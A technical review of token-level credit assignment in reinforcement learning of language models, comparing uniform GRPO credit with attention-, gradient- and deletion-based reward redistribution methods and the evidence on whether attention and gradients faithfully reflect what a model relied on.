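# Unfaithful attribution and systematically misplaced credit in reinforcement learning of language models

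## How does one score for a whole response become credit for each token?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a scorer gives the response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it acts as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The scorer may be a reward model, a separate network trained to rate responses, usually on human preference data, or it may be a program that checks the final answer. Either way, the scorer usually produces one number for the whole response, called the sequence reward.

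A single score for a whole response does not show which tokens were responsible for it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Some methods assign credit by attribution, using attention weights, gradients or deletion tests to estimate how much each token contributed to the model's output. These estimates can be wrong. Random errors make training noisier, while systematic errors could teach the policy unintended behavior.

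### Tokens as actions

In reinforcement learning, a language model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and its action is the next token, which is added to the end of the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the ordinary reward as zero for every token except the last, which receives the whole response's score.

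Training then follows the policy gradient. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils it down to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable in that place. The credit, $\Psi_t$, is a number that makes the token more likely if positive and less likely if negative, and its size scales the change to the parameters. The full update is the sum of these changes over all the tokens.

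Credit on a token changes the parameters that shaped the token's probability. It strengthens the computation that produced the token, whether that computation multiplied two numbers or placed a comma, and this also affects the model's responses to other prompts that use the same computation. The less probable the token was, the larger the push. Per unit of credit, the gradient on the chosen token's raw score is one minus its probability, so a token to which the policy gave 99% probability gets a push of 0.01, and one to which it gave 30% gets 0.7.

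### Where the credit number comes from

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, leaves the reward on the last token and trains a second network beside the policy. This network is the value function $V$, which predicts from any partial response how much reward is still to come. *CDE* (2025) gives the usual formula for turning those predictions into token credit:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{l-t}\,\delta_l, \qquad \delta_l = r_l + \gamma V(s_{l+1}) - V(s_l)$$

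The result is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the token did than expected. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. With $\lambda = 0$, the credit for any token but the last is the change in the prediction when that token arrived. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the final reward minus the prediction made before the token. PPO also limits how much one batch of data can change a token's probability.

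So PPO does give each token its own credit, but the credit is only as good as $V$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the value network is typically about as large as the policy, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, drops the value function. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and sets

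$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

for every token $t$ of response $i$. Take eight responses of which two are correct, scored 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every token in a correct response gets about +1.73 and every token in a wrong one about −0.58. This is uniform credit. There is a reason for it beyond convenience: the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so multiplying the whole response's gradient by one number multiplies each token's gradient by that same number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this formulation simple and scalable, and adds that it leaves open which tokens caused the success or failure.

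Reward redistribution keeps the sequence reward $R$ but splits it among the tokens:

$$r_t = w_t R, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

There are several ways to set the token weights $w_t$. Chan and colleagues take them from the reward model's attention. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the response after each new token and credits that token with the change in the score. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary training assigns the 0.8 to the end-of-text marker. RED gives "Yes" the largest share and the other tokens smaller amounts, some of them negative.

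In practice, token rewards do not always add up exactly to the response's score. RED's token rewards add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone, which does not depend on the tokens in the response. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, compute gradient-based weights that sum to one within each reasoning step, but they scale these weights by 0.5 and add them to the step's reward, which every token still receives in full. They do this because the attributions can be noisy, and the shared reward limits the effect of that noise.

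### Noisy but unbiased

Suppose the prompt asks for 12 × 15 + 8, which is 188, and the policy writes, "First, 12 × 15 = 170. Then 170 + 8 = 178." The multiplication is wrong, but the addition is correct. An answer checker gives the response 0, and uniform credit penalises every token in it, including the addition and the word "First".

This looks unjust, and for a single response it is. Over many responses the injustice washes out. Say that after "12 × 15 =" the policy writes "180" three times in four and "170" otherwise, treating each number as one token. From "180" it goes on to a correct answer 80% of the time, and from "170" never. Its overall success rate is then 60%, and with 0.6 as the baseline every token gets +0.4 in a correct response and −0.6 in a wrong one. Now average over responses:

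- "First" appears in correct and wrong responses at the general rate, so it gets 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.
- "180" gets 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2.
- "170" gets −0.6 every time.

These are the tokens' true advantages. Writing "180" raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, writing "170" drops it to zero, and writing "First" leaves it unchanged.

The final "178" also gets −0.6 whenever it follows "170", although its true advantage is 0, since by then nothing could make the answer correct. The average update is still right despite the wrong average credit, because "179" would also have got −0.6 in that place, and an equal penalty on every available option leaves their probabilities unchanged on average.

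The general argument has two steps. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability. Averaging over everything that comes after the token turns the reward $R$ into $Q(s_t, a_t)$, the expected reward given that choice. And because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, the average of $g_t$ alone is zero, so any quantity that does not depend on the choice can come off without changing the average. Lambert's textbook uses this to justify baselines, and *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact to add any term independent of the action. Taking off the expected reward before the choice, $V(s_t)$, gives

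$$\mathbb{E}[R\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t))\, g_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[A(s_t,a_t)\, g_t \mid s_t]$$

On average, then, uniform credit produces the same update as perfect knowledge of every token's advantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reach the matching conclusion from the other side: if the policy's own advantages serve as extra step rewards, the policy gradient is the one that outcome rewards alone would have given. (Their method gets its gains by measuring advantages under a different policy.)

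In practice, GRPO is not exactly unbiased. Lambert's textbook explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The common practice of averaging over each response's length is also not part of the formal derivation. But neither practice favours one token over another within a response.

Uniform credit is noisy. In the example, the credit on "First" averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.49. After 100 responses, its average is still typically off by 0.05, a quarter of the real advantage of "180", and a long response contains thousands of tokens like "First". Zhang considers uniform credit workable for single reasoning responses but expects noise to overwhelm the signal in agent runs of 100,000 to a million tokens. Token weights are meant to reduce this noise. *ARCA* (2026) acknowledges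 that weighting tokens adds bias relative to the uniform estimator but can cut the variance substantially. Whether the lower variance justifies the added bias depends on what the weights measure.

### What a token weight might measure

People who design token weights have at least three different quantities in mind.

One is score dependence, which is what the scorer's output actually depended on. Changing one token while keeping the rest of the response fixed shows how much the score depends on that token. Wu and colleagues define each token's weight as the change in reward when a padding token replaces it.

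Another is quality, meaning what made the response good or bad. Human annotators try to identify this when they mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. The advantage instead measures how much choosing this token changed the expected reward, compared with the other tokens the policy might have chosen there, and it lets the rest of the response change too. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) moves toward this by scoring a step with the probability that the final answer will be correct given the text so far, rather than judging the step in isolation. Setlur and colleagues use the change in that probability from one step to the next.

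For the arithmetic response the three quantities come apart completely:

| Token | Score dependence (answer checker) | Quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | none | harmless | 0 |
| "170", the product | none | wrong | −0.6 |
| "178", the final answer | all of it | correct sum of a wrong number | 0 |

The checker reads only the last number, so replacing "178" with "188" raises the score from 0 to 1, while changing anything else leaves it at 0. An attribution that put all the weight on "178" would correctly identify what the score depends on but miss the mistake that led to it.

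A reward model makes the problem worse, because its score can depend on anything in the text. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process reward models, which score each reasoning step, may reward fluent but incorrect solutions. Suppose such a model rated the response above highly because of "First" and "Then". Weights concentrated on those two words would correctly describe the score but not the response's quality. They could also misrepresent the advantage, because if the policy opens nearly every solution with "First", choosing that word barely changes the expected score.

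Quality and advantage can also differ. If the policy usually noticed the slip and recomputed the product, "170" would lower expected reward only slightly but would still be false. Setlur and colleagues go further, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer. The advantage is also measured in the scorer's own units, so if a reward model has a quirk, meaning that it gives high scores to a feature that improves nothing, the advantage has the same quirk. Zhang advises against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single unspecified "credit", and keeping them separate would make much of the literature easier to read.

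### Faithful attributions and two kinds of error

Faithfulness concerns only score dependence. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model's output depended on. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this into two conditions. *Agreement* requires the attribution to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input. *Validity* requires the intervention to be of a kind that occurred in training, since otherwise the change in output may only show how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

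Errors need a definition that works for any of the three quantities. Let $w_t$ be the weight a method gives to token $t$, $w_t^*$ the correct share of whichever quantity the weight is meant to measure, and $e_t = w_t - w_t^*$ the error. Let $\phi_t$ be a surface feature of the token, something a reader could record without understanding the text: its position, how common it is, whether it is punctuation or a stock connective. The error is random with respect to that feature if

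$$\mathbb{E}[e_t \mid \phi_t = f] = 0 \quad \text{for every value } f$$

and systematic if the average differs from zero for some value.

Errors need to be averaged over tokens that share a feature, such as full stops, rather than over all tokens. When the weights and the correct shares both sum to one, the errors within a response sum to zero under any method, so an overall average would make every method look fair. Suppose a method gives full stops an average share of 0.02 when the correct share is 0.005. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average error over 10,000 independent full stops has a standard deviation of 0.0002. The average excess is still 0.015, and other tokens receive too little by the same total.

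This is narrower than the usual notion of bias. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, measures bias as the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the average estimate and the true advantage. An estimator can have large gaps of this kind yet overestimate the advantage of one comma and underestimate that of the next. These errors repeat whenever the same context comes up, but they don't teach the model to use commas more or less in general.

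Whether an error is systematic also depends on what the weights are meant to measure. Advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start, so they can also be converted into shares. In the response with "170", the total is 0 − 0.6, and "170" holds the entire share. Weights that are perfectly faithful to the answer checker put a weight of 1 on the last number in every response. They have no error as a measure of score dependence, but they err in both directions as a measure of advantage. Assume that every failure after "180" is a slip in the last number. The last number's correct share is then 0 after "170", one half in a correct response (0.2 out of 0.4), and four thirds when it is wrong after a correct product (−0.8 out of −0.6). These cases make up 25%, 60% and 15% of responses, so the correct share averages 0.5. A weight of 1 is therefore too high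 by 0.5 on average, which is a systematic error tied to position.

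## How do attention, gradients and deletion tests turn into token rewards?

Dividing a reward by attribution requires one number per token, and these numbers have to come from a reward model trained to produce a single score. Four published methods obtain them differently. Attention Based Credit uses the reward model's attention, P2T uses its gradients, and SCAR and RED have it score altered or shortened versions of the response.

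### Attention Based Credit

Reward models and policies are both transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's internal representation by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The mixing proportions, called attention weights, are positive and sum to one. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. A reward model calculates its score from the final token's representation, so that token's weights in the last layer show how much the last round of mixing drew from each token.

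Chan and colleagues use these weights as shares of the reward. Their method, ABC for short, averages the last layer's weights over the heads, keeps only the weights on the response, and rescales them to sum to one. Writing $\alpha_t$ for the result, $R$ for the sequence reward and $T$ for the last token, the token reward is

$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbf{1}[t = T]$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ puts the whole reward on the last token, as usual, and setting $\beta = 1$ distributes all of it according to the attention weights. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model already calculates these weights. However, the reward model and the policy must split text into the same tokens.

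Since attention weights are never negative, every token reward has the same sign as the total. If a response scores +2, the parts that lowered the score still receive positive rewards. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that a response with both good and bad parts will have a total closer to zero, so it affects training less. That argument works for an even mixture, but less well for nine good sentences and one bad one, where the total is high and the bad sentence receives part of it.

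### P2T: a gradient in place of a deletion

P2T, short for "process-to-token", is the padding-token method of Wu and colleagues. Replacing the tokens one at a time would take one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate all the changes in reward at once with a gradient. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ (the vector that represents it at the network's input), $e_\varnothing$ the embedding of the padding token, which serves as the "null" token, and $R(E)$ the reward for the whole sequence of embeddings. The influence of token $i$ is then

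$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^{\top} (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The gradient gives the slope of the reward at the actual token. Multiplying it by the distance to the null token assumes that the slope is constant over that distance. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the slopes for every token.

P2T applies this to a process reward model's reward for step $s$, written $R_s$, which is positive for a good step and negative for a bad one. Within each step, the method turns influences into shares by size alone and adds a bonus to the step's reward:

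$$w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s$$

The default for $\eta$ is 0.5. The token reward $r_i$ is then added to the usual GRPO advantage, which comes from checking the final answer.

Unlike attention, the gradient estimate has a sign, and taking the absolute value discards it. In a good step, a token that lowered the reward model's score a lot gets a larger bonus than one that raised it a little. In a bad step, the token that raised the score most can receive the largest penalty.

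### SCAR: deletions in every order

Deleting one token at a time is known to undervalue redundant text. If two sentences in a response give the same correct reason, and either would be enough for a high score, deleting one doesn't change the score because the other is still there. Both sentences therefore appear worthless.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They cut the response into $N$ spans, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any subset $S$ of the spans, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when those spans stay in place and blank spaces fill the rest. The credit for span $u_i$ is

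$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{u_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{u_i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of all spans. In other words, add the spans one at a time in a random order, note how much the score changes when $u_i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders. The two redundant sentences now split the credit, because each arrives first half the time. The values can be negative, and they always add up to the full score.

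The exact calculation scores every subset of spans, which means more than a million subsets for 20 spans. SCAR therefore uses a shortcut called the Owen value, which groups the spans into a hierarchy, tries subsets only within a span's own group, and keeps or removes the other groups whole. The number of subsets to score then grows with the square of the number of spans, $N$.

SCAR assigns all of a span's credit to its last token. When the spans are sentences, that token is usually a full stop, so PPO has to propagate the credit back to the words responsible for it. SCAR also needs a scorer that can judge text with spans missing. Cao and colleagues point out that this requirement may rule out programs that only check a final answer.

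### RED: scores for an unfinished response

As a formula, RED's token reward is

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ the response up to token $t$. This needs no extra runs of the reward model. In the models that Li and colleagues use, a small output layer turns the last token's representation into the score. RED applies the same layer at every position and subtracts neighbouring results.

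The reward model learned from pairs of complete responses and was never trained to score partial ones. RED therefore depends on how well the model extrapolates.

### One response under all four methods

An invented example shows how much the methods can differ. A film review consists of two words, "not bad". The reward model gives the empty response 0, "not" alone −0.2, "bad" alone −1.0, and the full response +0.6. Suppose the final attention weights are 0.2 on "not" and 0.8 on "bad", and that P2T's gradient estimate is exact.

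- P2T: removing "not" costs 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6, and removing "bad" costs 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The shares are two thirds and one third.
- SCAR: "not" adds −0.2 if it comes first and 1.6 if it comes second, which averages 0.7. "Bad" adds −1.0 or 0.8, which averages −0.1.
- RED: "not" takes the score from 0 to −0.2, and "bad" takes it from −0.2 to 0.6.

| Method | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
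|---|---|---|
| ABC | +0.12 | +0.48 |
| P2T (the part it divides, before scaling by $\eta$) | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| SCAR | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| RED | −0.20 | +0.80 |

Each row adds up to 0.6. P2T, SCAR and RED use the same four scores, with no estimation error, but give different results for which word earned more and which, if either, did harm. So there is no single correct way to divide even score dependence among tokens. The division depends on which comparison the designer chose, and an error can only be measured against that choice.

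None of the rows is the advantage either. If the policy nearly always follows "not" with "bad", the expected score after "not" is near 0.6, yet RED gives that word −0.20 even though it made the good review possible. Cao and colleagues mention a version of SCAR that would come closer, in which the policy fills the gaps and $v(S)$ is the expected reward over its completions, but they use blanks for practical reasons.

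### Density and placement

Any of these methods could help training for two reasons. They spread the reward along the response instead of giving it only at the end (density), and they give some tokens more of it than others (placement). Only placement depends on the attribution. Chan and colleagues ran the control needed to separate the two, which spreads the reward evenly across the response.

Density can help PPO by itself. In PPO's advantage formula, a reward $l$ tokens ahead enters with weight $\lambda^l$ when the discount is 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, a reward 100 tokens ahead has a weight of about 0.006, and the value function must supply the rest. An even split puts some reward close to every token. (This is not the same as GRPO's uniform credit, since PPO adds up the rewards that follow a token and an early token has more of them ahead of it.)

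Chan and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks: writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and single-turn dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. They report the average reward during training. Cao and colleagues used the same kinds of task, with a smaller model for summaries, and report the reward on test prompts after training. In the table, density is the result with the even split minus the result with the ordinary reward, and placement is the result with the method minus the result with the even split.

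| Method and task | Reward at end only | Even split | Method | Density | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | +0.66 | +0.11 |
| ABC, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| ABC, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | −0.61 | +1.72 |
| SCAR, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 | −0.76 | +1.14 |
| SCAR, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 | +0.08 | +2.67 |
| SCAR, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 | +0.87 | +1.54 |

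In dialogue, ABC's largest-scale test, density accounts for 86% of the gain. If the runs are independent, Chan and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals put the placement gain at 0.11 ± 0.07 in dialogue, 0.15 ± 0.23 in summaries and 1.72 ± 0.25 in film reviews. The reward model's attention therefore made a large difference in film reviews, a small one in dialogue and possibly none in summaries. Film reviews are also the task where a few emotional words could plausibly decide the score.

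An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary training 69% of the time. The judge did not compare either with responses from the even split, so this result can't separate the effect of attention weighting from the effect of spreading the reward across tokens.

The effect of reward density changes sign between the two papers in both dialogue and film reviews, even though Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for those tasks. Different measurements may explain some of this, because an average over training favours methods that learn quickly. The effect also depends on response length. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, ordinary training often collapsed, while every method with spread-out rewards, including the even split, stayed stable. They had not searched widely for settings that might have kept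 ordinary training stable.

Placement helps in all six rows, but each result comes from the people who designed the method. ABC did worse when others tested it. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and got an average reward of −0.43 with ABC, against 1.46 with plain PPO. LLaMA3-8B scored 2.51 before any reinforcement learning, 2.48 with ABC and 3.97 with PPO. They suspect that attention does not capture what the reward model rewards. Cao and colleagues could not reproduce the original summarisation results and moved to a different codebase. They also show a film review in which ABC places a large share of the reward on the closing full stop and almost none on the important early words.

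RED itself scored 3.48 and 5.63 in the same question-answering tests, well above plain PPO. Li and colleagues did not test an even split of the reward across tokens, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from where RED places the reward. To test how accurate the placement has to be, they added random noise to every token's reward, then adjusted the last token's reward to restore the total. RED still beat ordinary training when the noise was as large as the natural variation among the token rewards. But the noise averaged zero for every kind of token, so the test covers only random errors, not systematic ones.

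### What P2T's ablations separate

Wu and colleagues take P2T apart more thoroughly. The figures below are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step reward, equal within each step | 50.6 |
| Full P2T, padding token as the null token | 53.8 |
| Full P2T, but keeping the sign of each influence | 52.6 |
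| Full P2T, average of all embeddings as the null token | 52.5 |
| Full P2T, all-zero vector as the null token | 51.4 |
| Full P2T, end-of-turn marker as the null token | 50.3 |

Of the 5.8 points gained, 2.6 come from adding the process reward model's judgments and 3.2 from dividing them unequally within steps. The 3.2 points are surprising because the division changes the rewards so little. In a step of 100 tokens, the average share is 1%, so the average bonus is 0.5% of the step's reward, and even a token with a 20% share gets only 10% extra. Halving $\eta$ to 0.25 still gives 53.5. Either a few heavily weighted tokens matter a great deal, or some of the 3.2 points is variation between training runs. The ablations include only one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

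The natural control would be random or shuffled weights, which would show whether any unequal division helps, but Wu and colleagues report no such test. Their comparison of null tokens is a partial substitute. All four versions divide the reward unequally by the same formula, yet the end-of-turn marker does slightly worse than equal shares, which is evidence against the idea that any unequal weights help. The choice of null token also changes accuracy by 3.5 points, more than the entire gain from redistribution. Wu and colleagues attribute the marker's result to its association with a complete response. Completeness is part of what the reward model scores, so inserting the marker adds a signal instead of removing one.

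It is harder to explain why the signed version scores 1.2 points lower, since it uses more information and avoids rewarding tokens that hurt a good step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative amounts within a step do not balance. The gradient estimate may also be better at identifying influential tokens than at distinguishing those that help from those that hurt. If so, dropping the sign removes noise but sometimes rewards tokens that hurt the step.

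### Reading the policy's own attention

When a program checks the answer, there is no reward model to inspect, so some researchers use the policy's attention instead. This measures which tokens the rest of the response drew on, regardless of how those tokens affected the score. Chan and colleagues tested this variant of ABC on film reviews. It did slightly better than an even split of the reward and about as well as ordinary training, but much worse than the version that used the reward model's attention.

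In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) are more selective. They separate attention heads that attend mostly to nearby text (local heads) from those that attend far back (global heads), and compute two measures. The first is how far back the local heads attend from each token, capped at 10 tokens. This distance tends to jump at the start of a new phrase, and they call the tokens at these jumps "preplan" tokens. The second is how much attention a token receives, through the global heads, from tokens 10 to 100 positions later. Tokens with high values are "anchors". They multiply the GRPO advantage by 1.5 for the top 40% of tokens on either measure. A combined rule gives the bonus to anchors, but passes part of it to the preceding preplan token if nearby text largely determined the anchor.

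These experiments include a control that P2T lacks, which is to boost randomly chosen tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, random boosts left Qwen3-4B-Base at 37.1%, the same as plain GRPO, while the combined rule reached 39.2%. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO scored 39.4%, random boosts 39.6% and the combined rule 43.2%. Boosting the bottom 40% lowered accuracy to 32.5%. The ranking clearly contains useful information, but random boosts can also help. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, they raised accuracy from 52.6% to 55.0%, nearly a quarter of the combined rule's gain.

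Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, introduce FlowTracer, which follows attention over several hops from the prompt to the answer. Let $W_{ik}$ be the attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers. FlowTracer first works backward from the answer to find how much of each token's influence gets there, then rescales the links so that no influence goes to dead ends:

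$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

with $h = 1$ at the virtual endpoint attached to the answer. It then sends one unit of flow forward from the prompt and ranks tokens by how much passes through them. Boosting the top 40% by 1.5 gives 39.4% on the smaller Qwen model, against 37.2% for random tokens. Choosing tokens by gradient size gives 36.7%, although with responses of up to 8,192 tokens it does beat random choice, 46.3% to 44.7%.

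Using the flow values directly as weights lowers accuracy to 28.7%, more than eight points below plain GRPO, because a few tokens carry most of the flow and dominate the update. Raising the multiplier for the top 40% of tokens from 1.5 to 3 lowers accuracy nearly as much. The attribution is useful here as a rough ranking for giving the top tokens a mild boost.

The tokens that FlowTracer picks are often punctuation, line breaks and mathematical symbols. Dong and colleagues repeated the training, boosting only high-flow structural delimiters, and reached 38.8%, about three quarters of the full gain. Boosting only tokens with semantic content gave 37.6%. They interpret delimiters as places where the model gathers information from earlier text. There is also some causal evidence that high-flow tokens in general affect the answer. Blocking attention to the top 20% of them changed the final answer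 46% of the time, compared with 30% for random tokens.

Even if that interpretation is right, credit on the delimiter trains a different computation from the one the attribution identifies. Later tokens attend to the internal state at the delimiter's own position, but the model predicts the delimiter one position earlier, so the gradient from that prediction never passes through the state at the delimiter. The boost changes how likely the model is to write a full stop there, and it improves the information stored at the full stop only indirectly, through parameters that the two computations share.

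## Do attention weights and gradients show what a model relied on?

Attention Based Credit uses attention weights to divide up a reward, and P2T uses gradients. Both methods rely on the assumption that these numbers reflect what the reward model's score depended on. Researchers have been testing that assumption since at least 2018, but the main experiments used classifiers, which label text or images, and text generators, rather than reward models.

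### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running internal state. Their networks used attention to assign a weight to the state at each word, then predicted a label or an answer from the weighted average of the states. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

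Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had a tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. On newsgroup posts, its tau with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and deletions generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

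Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network was lowering the correlation. Its state at each word also contains information about the other words, so a weight on a position doesn't apply only to the word there. When they replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately, the tau between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This matters for ABC because it takes its weights from a transformer's last layer, after all the earlier layers have mixed information between positions.

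When two measures disagree, the agreement test can't show which is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of every word, so disagreement about hundreds of irrelevant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace doubted that this fully explained attention's low agreement with the other measures, because it should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletions just as much.

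In the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative review, the network attended heavily to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of 0.006. For many other texts, they found very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was the diabetes data, where a few words decide the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

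Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the agreement results but disputed the replacement test. They argued that a trained component computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. A film review in the dataset averages 179 words, and a network can combine 179 numbers into the same prediction in many ways.

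They then checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, so shuffling attention there could hardly have changed much. On the diabetes dataset, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, the imitator scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, and their attention weights diverged by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863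 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitator's weights.

Both results matter for ABC. Two reward models could give nearly identical scores to every response but have different attention weights, so ABC would train the policy with different token rewards. The scores alone wouldn't show which division of the reward was right. The simpler network shows that learned attention can pick out useful words. That would be enough to explain why ABC's weights helped so much on film reviews, but it is not evidence that the weights are faithful, because they can be high on words that carry sentiment even if the model relied on something else. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and warned against expecting attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

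Average attention can be nearly the same whether a model follows an instruction or breaks it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a language model with prompts that forbid it to use a particular word, which it sometimes uses anyway. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper describes attention as a routing signal that controls how much a position passes on, while the effect also depends on what the position contains and what later layers do with it. Because these figures are averages over heads, they could hide one head that made the difference.

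### Sanity checks for gradients

Gradient methods became popular for explaining image classifiers. They produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. People often judged these maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on appearance. One replaces the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't reflect what the network learned.

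Plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result that matters more for P2T. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird. The sizes of its values stayed correlated with those in the original map, but the correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Much of the pattern in the sizes came from the input rather than from what the network had learned.

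P2T also multiplies a gradient by an input, namely the difference between a token's embedding $e_i$ and the padding embedding $e_\varnothing$, and it keeps only the size. Suppose the reward model had learned nothing and its gradient $g$ consisted of independent normal random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average influence would then be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|g^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)\big| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\lVert e_i - e_\varnothing\rVert$$

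Tokens whose embeddings are far from the padding token's would receive larger shares, regardless of what they contributed to the response. This is only a possible source of error in P2T, because a trained reward model's gradients are not random. It also matters only if the distances differ much between tokens. But dropping the sign removes the part of the product that was most sensitive to the trained weights in the image experiments.

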